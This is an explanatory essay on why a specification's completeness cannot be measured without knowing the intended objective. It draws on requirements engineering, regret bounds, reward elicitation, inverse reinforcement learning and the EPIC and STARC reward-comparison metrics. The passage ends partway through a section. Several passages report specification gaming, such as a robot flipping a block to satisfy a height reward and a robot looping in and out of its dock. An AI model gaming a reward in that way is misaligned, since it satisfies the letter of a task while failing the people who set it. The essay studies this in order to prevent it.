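# Why the completeness of a specification cannot be measured without access to the intended objective

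## What does it mean to call a specification complete?

A specification is whatever a person gives to a system to settle what counts as success. It can be a written instruction, a rubric for graders, a suite of tests, a contract inside a program, or a reward function, which is a formula that assigns a number to a machine-learning system's behaviour so that training can increase that number. The intended objective is what the specification's author wants, including the parts the author never wrote down. A specification is complete when satisfying it amounts to doing what its author intended. Measuring how close a specification comes to being complete would require comparing it with the intended objective, which is not available for the comparison.

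*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), an introduction for policymakers, distinguishes the ideal specification (a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes), the design specification (what the designer builds into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Its example is a robot that has to carry a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Because that formula doesn't include the state of the mug, the robot loses no points if it delivers the mug on time and to the right place but cracks it by setting it down too hard.

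Real systems have exploited gaps of this kind by satisfying the letter of a specification while failing the intended objective, which researchers call specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the robot was not touching the block. The robot flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. A better reward, they suggest, would also require the block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A completeness score is supposed to show whether these three conditions are enough before a robot exploits a missing one.

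Gaps differ in how much they cost, and the usual measure of the cost is regret. A policy is a rule that fixes how a system acts in each situation; "flip the block" is a crude one. Write f(x) for how good policy x is by the intended objective and g(x) for its score under the specification, with both on the same scale. The system ends up with the policy x̂ that maximises g. The author would have preferred x*, which maximises f. Regret is the difference f(x*) − f(x̂). A theorem in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) bounds this quantity for any set of options, and the bound amounts to

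f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of [f(x*) − g(x)] + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)].

Regret equals [f(x*) − g(x̂)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)]. Because x̂ has the highest score under g, the first bracket is at most f(x*) − g(x) for any other x, and the second is at most the worst overestimate anywhere. So a specification may underrate many good policies and still produce little regret, provided that it scores one good policy fairly. A single badly overrated policy, like the one in the flipped block, can be enough to cause large regret. Both terms of the bound contain f, however, so nobody can evaluate it without the intended objective.

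### One request, two correct programs

The difficulty arises even in simple programming requests, where no system is looking for loopholes. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Given the list [1,2,3,2,4], a program that keeps one copy of each number returns [1,2,3,4], while a program that removes every number occurring more than once returns [1,3,4]. A user could reasonably want either. A language model asked for the code will typically write `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number in the original order. This code is correct for a user who meant the first reading, but gives a wrong answer on every list that contains a repeat for a user who meant the second. The request and the program are the same in both cases, so studying them cannot show which reading the user meant.

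Lahiri removes the ambiguity by writing the intention down as a postcondition, a checkable statement that must hold of the output when the program finishes. For the second reading he gives two postconditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The output [1,2,3,4] fails the first because 2 occurs twice in the input.

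Yet these two statements also allow outputs the user may not want. The output [4,3,1] satisfies both. So does [1,1,3,4], because 1 occurs once in the input and neither statement limits how many copies of it the output may contain. Most people who ask for duplicates to be removed would object to an output that contains one. Whether the reordered list is wrong depends on whether the user cares about order, which the postcondition doesn't specify. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is an independent source of right answers.

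A specification is complete relative to an intended objective when every policy (here, every program) that satisfies the specification also satisfies the objective. Lahiri's postcondition is incomplete for anyone who objects to [1,1,3,4], because some programs that satisfy it produce that list. The definition does not cover the opposite failing, a specification so strict that it rules out policies its author would have welcomed. A specification that no policy can satisfy also counts as complete, because no policy can satisfy it and fail the objective.

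### What the text alone can settle

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that establishes what a system should do, has long used "complete" in two senses. Zowghi and Gervasi (2003), in *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, trace both to a list by Barry Boehm. On that list, a complete requirements document leaves nothing "to be determined", refers to no undefined objects, and lacks no information. A reader can find placeholders and references to undefined objects using the document alone, and a document without them is internally complete. Information counts as missing only by comparison with something outside the document, so a document that lacks none is called externally complete. When the comparison is with what the author wants, external completeness means completeness relative to the author's intention.

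Software can check a specification's internal completeness. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes a technique developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory for requirements written as tables. The technique treats the specified system as a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states, and detects missing cases, circular definitions and nondeterminism (more than one possible response to the same circumstances). It does not require any knowledge of what the customer intended.

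A small mathematical case makes plain both what such a check delivers and where it stops. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, explains a property called sufficient completeness, which John Guttag and Jim Horning introduced in 1978. His example specifies points on a line through three operations: `new` creates a point at the origin, `move` shifts a point by a whole number, and `x` gives a point's position. Two axioms fix their behaviour:

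x(new) = 0

x(move(p, m)) = x(p) + m

The specification is sufficiently complete if the axioms yield a value for every well-formed question about position. Take a point that starts at the origin, moves by −2 and then by 4. The second axiom turns x(move(move(new, −2), 4)) into x(move(new, −2)) + 4, then into x(new) − 2 + 4, and the first axiom reduces that to 2. Each use of the second axiom removes one `move`, so a proof by induction covers expressions of any length. Such a proof needs only the specification itself. Meyer adds that no general procedure can decide the property for every specification of this type, though the proof for a particular one is usually not too hard.

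Suppose the author deletes the first axiom. Then x(new) has no value, and anyone can see the gap without knowing what the specification is for. Suppose instead that the author keeps both axioms but types a minus sign in place of the plus. The same induction still shows that every question has an answer, so the specification is as complete as before in the internal sense. But it is useless for its purpose, because every point now moves the wrong way.

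A specification can also be internally incomplete and still cover everything its user cares about. If it leaves the order of the output open, it contains an unresolved choice, but this does no harm to a user who has no preference about order. Engineers have good reason to run internal checks, which can find questions that the author ought to answer. But these checks cannot show whether the answers already in the text are the ones the author wanted, or whether the author has overlooked a subject altogether.

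### "Complete with respect to what?"

Meyer raises this question and explains why it has no satisfying answer. To certify a requirements document as complete, an engineer would need a fuller description of everything the customers want and everything the environment imposes, and someone would then have to certify that description too. He finds the same problem in a 1998 standard from the engineering body IEEE, where one criterion of completeness is that the document include "all requirements". He dismisses this as a tautology. He keeps the criterion that the document define the software's response to every realizable class of input in every realizable class of situation, which closely resembles sufficient completeness. Designers who add formal assertions one at a time face the same regress in practice. The University of Cambridge's *Is a formal specification complete?* asks of such a designer,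 "but when does he stop?" He can always add another assertion, and his list may still permit behaviour he knows to be wrong.

Zowghi and Gervasi turn the comparison into logic. They require that

S ∪ D ⊨ R,

which means that the specification S, together with known facts D about the surroundings, logically guarantees the requirements R. If the guarantee holds, S and D are complete with respect to R. They also demand a separate proof that S and D do not contradict each other, and with good reason: in standard logic a contradiction entails everything, so a self-contradictory specification would pass any test of completeness. About R itself the formula is silent. To judge R they compare it with the version before it, and so on back along a chain to a first statement of business needs. They do not prove that statement correct. They assume it, and leave the burden of its correctness with the customer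 or with the analyst who first drew it up.

Zowghi and Gervasi's worked example is an automatic gate, and the first statement of needs is "Only authorized persons can enter the building". Several steps later, the requirements let in anyone with an authorised identity card. The next draft opens the gate when a person swipes such a card, and the proof fails because an employee with a valid card in a pocket now stays outside. This is a real omission. Zowghi and Gervasi choose a repair that leaves the requirements unchanged. They add to the facts about the surroundings that a person who doesn't swipe a card "is presumed not to have a card", and the proof then succeeds. This is a sensible way to run a gate, but it restores completeness by stipulation, and the gate behaves just as it did when the proof failed.

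Later the customer thinks of emergencies, when anyone should be able to enter. The requirements that had just passed are now incomplete, even though their wording hasn't changed.

Zowghi and Gervasi also define the degree of completeness as the share of statements in the reference (whatever the specification is compared with) that the requirements and the facts about the surroundings together entail. They do not compute it for the gate, but it is easy to work out. Against the original business need, the repaired requirements entail one statement out of one and score 1. In another variation, the customer also wants a log of who enters and when, and the same requirements score ½ against those two statements. Against the emergency version, taken as a single statement, they score 0. Changing only the reference therefore moves the score across its whole range. Zowghi and Gervasi also point out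 that the ratio does not measure how much any omission matters to the business.

Completeness relative to the intention is a relation between two things, as distance is, so a specification cannot have it on its own. For software requirements, the standard of comparison is never fully reliable. Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2023), in *Improving Requirements Completeness*, note that the outside sources used to check requirements may themselves be incomplete, and that the people doing the checking may not know all the relevant sources.

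### What stands in for the intention

The specification and the evidence normally available do not determine the score either, as a separate proof shows. Anyone who wants a number must therefore choose a substitute for the intended objective. Researchers have measured how far a specification departs from a "true reward", a reward function that they assume expresses the intended objective exactly. They have also listed what matters and counted the entries that the specification covers, or collected people's judgements of individual outputs and checked whether the specification ranks or grades those outputs the same way. They have checked specifications against tests with known answers and against deliberately wrong answers that a good specification should reject. They have given the same text to several independent readers and measured how far their results agreed. Finally, they have run systems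 under a specification and counted how often the systems gamed it.

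## Can completeness be worked out from the specification and the available evidence?

The request to remove duplicates from a list left two readings open, and nothing in its wording favoured either. But whoever wrote it may have left other evidence of what she wanted, such as earlier requests, comments on drafts or a record of the outputs she accepted. Whether such evidence can support a completeness score depends on a short argument:

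1. A score computed from the specification and the evidence alone comes out the same whenever the specification and the evidence are the same.
2. At least two possible objectives fit all the evidence, and satisfying the specification serves one of them well and the other badly.
3. The correct score depends on which of the two objectives the author holds.

It follows that the score is wrong for at least one of the two objectives. The error also has a minimum size. If the correct scores are a and b, any single number differs from one of them by at least half the distance between a and b. (The argument takes for granted that the author does hold one of the objectives. If she has settled on neither, the difficulty is of another kind.)

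More computing power would not help, which sets this limit apart from some better-known ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking whether a system satisfies an alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks (roughly, no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time) and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. These worst-case results concern checking a property that somebody has already stated, while the argument above applies when nobody has stated the property in full.

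### A reward function with one unknown weight

Suppose that a firm rewards its help-desk program with x, a measure of how many support tickets it closes. The firm also cares about y, a measure of its customers' goodwill, and its intended objective is x + w·y. Nobody has written down the weight w, which lies somewhere between 0 and 3. The program can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | x | y | Intended value | At w = 0 | At w = 1 | At w = 3 |
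|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 | 10 − 5w | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 + 3w | 4 | 7 | 13 |

A program that maximises x follows A. From w = 0 to w = 0.6, its regret is 0 because A is also the best policy by the firm's own objective. The regret is then 5w − 3 up to w = 1, and 8w − 6 above that. At w = 1, A is worth 5 and the best policy is worth 7, so the regret is 2. At w = 3, A is worth −5 and C is worth 13, so the regret is 18.

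The reward function, the policies and the evidence are the same throughout. If the evaluator must report a single figure between 0 and 18, reporting 9 limits the worst possible error to 9. Any other figure could be off by more than 9. Reporting the whole range avoids this error but gives the firm very little information.

Query access, the ability to ask the intender for verdicts on particular cases, can quickly narrow the range of possible regret. If the firm's manager prefers B to A, then 7 is more than 10 − 5w, so w must be above 0.6. If she also prefers B to C, then 7 is more than 4 + 3w, so w must be below 1. Between those two values, A's regret runs from 0 to 2. If accurate, these two answers shrink the interval to a ninth of its length. They also identify B as the best of the three policies, although w is still unknown.

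Suppose that policy A has a side effect that neither x nor y measures: it deletes customer records, which costs the firm 20. The manager compared the policies on x and y alone, so her answers still place w between 0.6 and 1. But A is really worth −10 − 5w, and its regret is 17 + 5w, which lies between 20 and 22, not between 0 and 2 as the evaluator calculated. Had the manager known about the deletion, she would have preferred B to A at any w, so her answer would have given no grounds for putting w above 0.6. The evaluator wrongly assumed that the intention had the form x + w·y, though the arithmetic and the manager's answers about x and y were correct.

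### Regret over a set of objectives

The interval in this example is a small case of a general method. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from a set of feasible reward functions, which may come from an expert's bounds, from answers to questions or from observed behaviour. Writing Regret(f, r) for the regret of policy f if r is the true reward, they define two further quantities:

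MaxRegret(f) = max over reward functions r in the set of Regret(f, r)

MinimaxRegret = min over policies f of MaxRegret(f)

An evaluator would score a specification by reporting MaxRegret(f), the upper end of the interval, for the policy f that the specification selects. With w anywhere between 0 and 3, this is 18 for A and 6 for each of B and C. A program that follows B two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time has a maximum regret of 4, and no other mixture does better, so the minimax regret is 4. After the manager's two answers, the minimax regret drops to 0 because B is best under every remaining w. These are all worst-case guarantees, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide how probable each objective is to calculate them.

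Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", where b was the midpoint of the current bounds. One rule asked about rewards that were both uncertain and often collected by the current best policy or its strongest alternative. It reduced minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, yet the intervals around the 50 rewards still had 67.8 per cent of their original total length. Another rule, which always halved the widest interval, reduced the total length to 15.6 per cent of the original but lowered regret more slowly.

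An evaluator who has to act on an incomplete specification may still find a provably optimal policy, or put a tight bound on the regret of a poor one, while most of the intended objective remains unknown. In a larger test, where two servers shared computing resources, regret was close to zero after the questions had touched only about 12 per cent of the 900 rewards.

The experiments also depended on knowing the true reward, which real evaluators don't. Regan and Boutilier drew it themselves and then placed bounds around it, so their set was certain to contain it. They could also compute each policy's true regret, which they describe as "not available in practice". If the set leaves out the true reward, as it did when policy A deleted records, the guarantee fails, and the evaluator may get no warning. Contradictory answers would sometimes reveal the problem. For example, if a manager preferred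 both A and C to B, no value of w would fit those answers, and the evaluator would know that something was wrong with the set. But consistent answers don't show that the set is large enough.

### Is this only the ordinary problem of induction?

The two-objectives argument applies only when some of the objectives that fit the evidence give the specification different scores. A sceptic may find the argument trivial, because any finite body of evidence fits more than one hypothesis and scientists take measurements all the same. The logic is short, but its condition isn't always met. A reward function that selected B, for example, would have a regret of exactly 0 under every w that the manager's answers allow, and anyone who accepts that set of objectives can compute the score.

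When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists commonly prefer the simplest, and an evaluator might hope to recover the intended objective in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether this works under very generous conditions. Their observer already knows a person's whole policy, that is, what she would do in every situation, and has to explain it by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p is a function that turns wants into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) equals the observed policy.

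Any reward function can be paired with a planner so that the pair fits the observed behaviour. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Suppose that a specification rewards S and that the selected policy maximises S. The person's observed behaviour fits equally well with their wanting S, in which case the selected policy has no regret, and with their wanting −S, in which case it is the worst policy available. Even a complete record of the person's behaviour is therefore compatible with both the best and the worst possible completeness scores.

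They illustrate the sign reversal with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his manner that he does. Either objective explains the call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

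Simplicity does not decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Changing the sign of the reward function and reversing the planner to compensate adds very little to that program. So a person's real objective and its opposite come out about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all:

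- The person wants nothing, and her planner always produces what she in fact does.
- The person wants only to perform, at each moment, the very action she performs, and she succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants never to perform the actions she performs, and she fails perfectly.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these explanations contain little else. The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer had the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

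They also claim that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with arguments and a conjecture, but no proof. For instance, a sensible account of a person has to specify how strongly an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. These reasons are plausible, but the case against completeness scores requires only a tie between an objective and its opposite.

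People still work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. Interpreting the manager's verdicts also requires them, since "I prefer B to A" is behaviour that reveals her objective only if she names the policy she values more. In the help-desk example, if she named the policy she values less, A and C would both have to be better than B, which no w allows. But the evaluator can rule this out only by assuming that the intention has the form x + w·y. Without that assumption, a manager who wants −(x + w·y) and always names the policy she likes less would give exactly the same answers.

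### What behaviour reveals under an assumed model

Engineers who infer objectives from behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, usually avoid the worst of this ambiguity by choosing the planner, which they call a behavioural model, in advance. Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much ambiguity remains once the model is chosen in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

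Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human behaviour, treats people as noisy optimisers who choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value, assuming the best choices afterwards, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Skalse and Abate prove that, under this model, a person's policy determines her reward function except for two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds rewards along the way that cancel out, so the total value of every policy shifts by the same amount. The second moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither changes the difference in value between two policies in the same environment, so neither affects regret. If the model is correct and β is known, an evaluator who knows someone's policy can therefore compute the regret of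 a specification exactly.

The estimated regret depends on β, which the manager's choices between A and B cannot determine. Suppose she chooses between them many times and picks B 7.4 times as often as A. If β = 1, B is worth 2 more than A, and if β = 2, it is worth only 1 more. Both values of β give the same ranking but different regrets.

A person who never makes mistakes reveals less about their objective than one who sometimes does. Skalse and Abate show that if a person is modelled as perfectly optimal, their behaviour identifies the best policies but generally not the order of the others. The exception is a problem with one state and two actions, where there is nothing else to order. A manager who always chose B would show that A is inferior, but not whether following A would cost the firm a little or a great deal. If she sometimes chose A by mistake, the frequency of her errors would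 give that information.

These positive results hold only in the environment where the evaluator observed the behaviour. Suppose an action leads to a red or a green result with equal probability. An objective that assigns 10 to red and 0 to green gives the action the same average value as one that assigns 0 to red and 10 to green, so the person behaves identically under both. In a new environment where the action always leads to red, its values under the two objectives differ by 10. Skalse and Abate find that none of the standard models guarantees reliable transfer to new environments. This is a serious limitation when a system will work in conditions its designers have not observed.

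No behavioural model is quite correct, either. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same two researchers conclude that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. One such error concerns the discount rate, which sets how much a person values later rewards relative to earlier ones. Their analysis also lets the evaluator consider only a chosen set of reward functions, but it then assumes that the set contains the true one. Regan and Boutilier's method makes the same assumption.

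### Does a prior over objectives solve the problem?

A Bayesian evaluator would assign a probability to each candidate objective instead of looking for the true one. This approach is sound and gives a single number, the expected regret, but that number depends on the prior. For policy A, the expected regret is 6.8 if every w between 0 and 3 is equally likely. It is 3.4 if the density falls linearly to zero at w = 3, and 10.2 if the density rises linearly from zero at w = 0. Each figure is the correct expectation for its prior, but none is the regret that the firm will suffer.

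Evidence can make the choice of prior matter much less. After the manager's two answers, the three expectations become 1.0, 0.97 and 1.08, so evaluators who disagreed widely at the start would report almost the same figure. All of them would be badly wrong if policy A deletes records, because all three priors gave that possibility a probability of zero. An evaluator who started with equal weights and allowed a 1 per cent chance of a side effect that adds 20 to the regret would report an expected regret of 1.2, or 3.0 with a 10 per cent chance. The manager's answers about x and y give no evidence about which percentage is right.

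A firm might estimate that percentage from its own history by counting how often its earlier specifications missed something similar. Its expected regret would then be a reasonable forecast for specifications like the earlier ones. A general preference for simple objectives cannot replace that record, because Armstrong and Mindermann found that it does not favor an objective over its opposite.

### Proofs from information theory

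Young (2025) claims a stronger result in *What is Harm?*, that no specification of harm can be complete when harm is defined outside the system. If this is correct, specifications of that kind would be known in advance to have gaps, and the two-objectives argument would be unnecessary for them. Young's proof compares two quantities. The entropy H(O) is the average number of bits needed to convey the correct classification O of cases as harmful or harmless. The mutual information I(O; S) is the number of bits that the specification S supplies about O. Young's theorem is that I(O; S) is always strictly less than H(O).

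Information theory guarantees that I(O; S) is never more than H(O), and that the two are equal when the specification fully determines the classification. The proof therefore has to rule out equality. Young does this by observing that O is external to the system and "contains information not present in" the specification, but the second claim is what needed proof, and it doesn't follow from the first. For example, a coin is external to a notebook, and the result of a fair toss has an entropy of one bit, but if someone writes the result down correctly, the notebook contains the whole bit. Defining "external" to mean that the specification doesn't fully determine the classification would make the theorem true by definition, but would give no reason to think that harm is external in that sense.

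The coin also undermines Young's supporting argument that any ambiguity in a concept must leave a gap. Young reasons that a specification cannot capture all of O because O has some entropy, but the coin has entropy too. So Young's theorem cannot support any conclusion about completeness. Even a sound version would answer a different question, since a specification might be complete without anyone being able to confirm it. For example, the reward function x gives the help-desk firm no regret if w is below 0.6 and policy A has no hidden costs.

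Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a bound whose assumptions are explicit. They treat the true reward as a random draw from a known distribution. A designer sends a message about it, and an agent builds a proxy reward function from that message and maximises it in an environment the agent knows thoroughly. Their safety threshold V is at most the average value of the best policy that somebody could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. They assume that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent of one another, and of what the environment makes achievable. The agent then reaches the threshold only if the proxy carries at least

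(1/p) × D(V ‖ q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the greatest average chance that an agent can bring about a particular outcome it aims for. The number q is the average true value of optimising the best reward function that somebody could pick without any information about the true one, plus half the standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case two weighted coins that land heads with probability V and q.

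For example, if V is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the designer has to supply about 2.3 million bits. The total is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the environment will make achievable, so the message has to identify enough good outcomes that the agent can probably achieve one of them.

Under these assumptions, an evaluator can reject a message on its length alone, without knowing the true reward, because a message shorter than the bound cannot bring the average result up to the threshold. But an evaluator can never tell from length that a message is good enough, and the bound concerns an average over possible true rewards, so it gives no score for a particular specification. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since people who value one outcome usually value similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting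 whole groups of outcomes share a value, and a bound of the same form still holds. The agent may need far fewer bits if it can reach some outcome in a group much more easily than it can reach any particular outcome. They also prove that even a few bits can be useful if the agent optimises less aggressively.

### Claims that an evaluator can still make

One verdict can prove that a specification is incomplete. If the manager prefers B to A, the reward function has selected a policy that she doesn't consider the best, whatever the value of w. Her verdict also shows that she would be better off with a specification that selected B, though nobody yet knows by how much. The list [1,1,3,4] likewise showed that the request to remove duplicates was incomplete.

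Such a verdict has to cover the whole outcome. If the manager looked only at x and y, and policy A also had an unlisted benefit worth 20, A would have been the right choice after all. Proving that a specification has no gaps is much harder, because the evaluator has to exclude every objective under which the selected policy does badly, and a verdict excludes only the objectives that conflict with it.

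An evaluator can also give an interval or an exact score if they state the assumptions behind it. "If the intention is x + w·y with w between 0 and 3, and the manager's answers about x and y are accurate, then the regret is between 0 and 2" is true even if policy A deletes customer records, though the first condition is then false. A reader who has the whole statement and later learns about the deletion can see which condition failed and recalculate the regret as 20 to 22. The interval alone wouldn't show them that it depended on a list of what the firm cares about.

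## What do metrics based on a true reward measure?

An evaluator who knows the true reward can score a specification by training a system on it and measuring the regret of the resulting policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give two reasons not to rely on this. Training may fail, which makes a good specification look bad. A bad specification may also pass because its errors don't matter in the test environment. For example, if the true reward ranks three outcomes A > B > C and the specification ranks them A > C > B, a system trained on either will pursue A. In a new environment where A is out of reach, the system trained on the specification will pursue C, the worst of the three. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the two reward functions without training a system, using a distance they call EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

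### How EPIC compares two reward functions

Suppose a robot should stay at its charging dock. The true reward function, R, gives 1 for each step that ends at the dock and 0 for any other step. A second reward function, R′, gives the same reward as R, plus 9 if the step ends at the dock and minus 10 if it begins there.

| Move | R | R′ | Either function after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away to away | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
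| Away to dock | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dock to away | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

Both functions have the same best policy, although R′ seems to give the robot no reason to stay at the dock. They differ by potential shaping, which does not change regret. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where s is the state before the move, s′ is the state after it, and Φ assigns a number to each state (here 10 for the dock and 0 for away). The discount factor γ, here 0.9, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Each time the robot arrives at the dock, it gains 9 and then loses 10 one step later. That loss is worth 9 after discounting, so it cancels the gain.

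EPIC begins by removing such differences. It replaces each reward function with an adjusted version,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action taken and E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn from distributions that the evaluator chooses. With equal weight on both states, R and R′ become identical, as the last column of the table shows.

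The evaluator next chooses a coverage distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible move, and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over that distribution. Multiplying all the rewards in one function by a positive constant, such as 2, does not change the correlation. EPIC then converts the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent functions are at distance 0, exact opposites are at distance 1, and uncorrelated functions are at about 0.71.

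Now suppose the specification gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot arrives at the dock from elsewhere, and nothing for staying. A robot that maximises this reward will keep leaving and coming back. If all four moves have equal weight, the specification has a correlation of 0.10 with the true reward and a distance of 0.67 from it. For a robot that starts away from the dock, going there and staying is worth 10 under the true reward, while repeatedly leaving and coming back is worth 5.3, so the regret is 4.7.

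### Does a small distance guarantee low regret?

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K depends on the coverage distribution. It must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any move is at least the probability that the best policy under either reward function makes that move at any given step. The theorem applies even in environments that nobody has tested, and the bound shrinks to zero along with the distance.

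For realistic distances, however, the bound can be very loose. An environment with ten states and five actions has 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 possible transitions, and a uniform coverage distribution gives each a probability of 1/500. If one of the two policies is certain to make a particular transition at some step, K must be 500. If every true reward is either 1 or −1, ‖R‖₂ is at least 1. With γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.995, the bound on regret is then at least 4,000. But every policy's return in this environment lies between −10 and 10, so regret can never exceed 20. The theorem can give a limit lower than 20 only at distances below 0.00025. Changing the discount factor would not help, because the bound and the greatest possible regret both grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

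A coverage distribution closer to what the two policies do would lower K, though never below 2 if the policies make entirely different moves. With K at 2, the bound for a distance of 0.05 is 16, slightly better than the bound of 20 that holds regardless. To match the coverage to the policies, an evaluator has to know them, including the best policy under the true reward.

EPIC ranked specifications much better than the theorem guarantees. Gleave and colleagues defined a true reward for a simulated maze, where a moving point had to get round a wall to reach a goal, and trained policies on several learned reward functions. Two functions at EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward produced policies that scored −5.5 and −5.6 by the true reward, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward itself. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced policies that scored −27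 and −31.

### Regret compared with what is at stake

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper that has Gleave among its authors, object to the presence of ‖R‖₂ in the bound. A reward function can contain very large numbers even when the choice of policy makes hardly any difference to the total. They would rather compare regret with the gap between the best and worst policies. Writing J(π) for the average discounted reward that policy π earns, they call a metric d *sound* if there is a constant U such that

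J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for any two reward functions and any two policies where R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. They prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment.

EPIC can assign a small distance to a specification that selects the worst possible policy. For example, a robot presses a left or a right button, and a lamp then turns red or green with equal probability, whichever button it pressed. The true reward and the specification both give 10 for red and −10 for green. The true reward also gives 1 for the left button and −1 for the right, while the specification swaps these two values. Since the robot cannot influence the lamp, only the button matters, and the specification favours the wrong one. Yet under uniform coverage the EPIC distance is only 0.10, because the lamp's colour accounts for most of the variation in both rewards, so they are highly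 correlated. If red and green are worth 100 and −100, the distance falls to 0.01. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, since ‖R‖₂ grows as fast as the distance shrinks.

The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) family of metrics handles this case correctly. These metrics average the reward for each action over the states it can lead to in the actual environment, which removes the lamp from the comparison. They also remove potential shaping, rescale both functions to a standard size and measure the distance between the results. In the example, the two resulting functions are exact opposites.

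Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound. They also prove a lower bound on worst-case regret. For some constant L, there is always a pair of policies, ranked by R₂ as before, whose regret is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). They call this property completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a specification. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and the distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Any other metric with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

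These guarantees hold for one environment at a time. If someone rewired the buttons so that left always gave red and right always gave green, the specification and the true reward would agree on the best policy, and EPIC would be right to place them a short distance apart. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this dependence on the environment as a serious limitation, since an evaluator can recompute the metric for any environment they can sample. It matters more when a specification will govern a system in circumstances nobody has foreseen.

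In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments were less reliable. In a simulated reaching task, sampling noise led to an estimated distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the five functions tested in the expected order, so such an estimate may help to choose between specifications, but its absolute value is weak evidence of how nearly complete any of them is.

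Both metrics take the true reward as an input. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparing against it is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". They suggest that researchers without the true reward could at least look for clusters of similar reward models.

### Which cases does the comparison cover?

An evaluator who has the true reward must still choose a coverage distribution for EPIC, and moves outside that distribution don't affect the distance. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to exploit this. In their maze, Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal.

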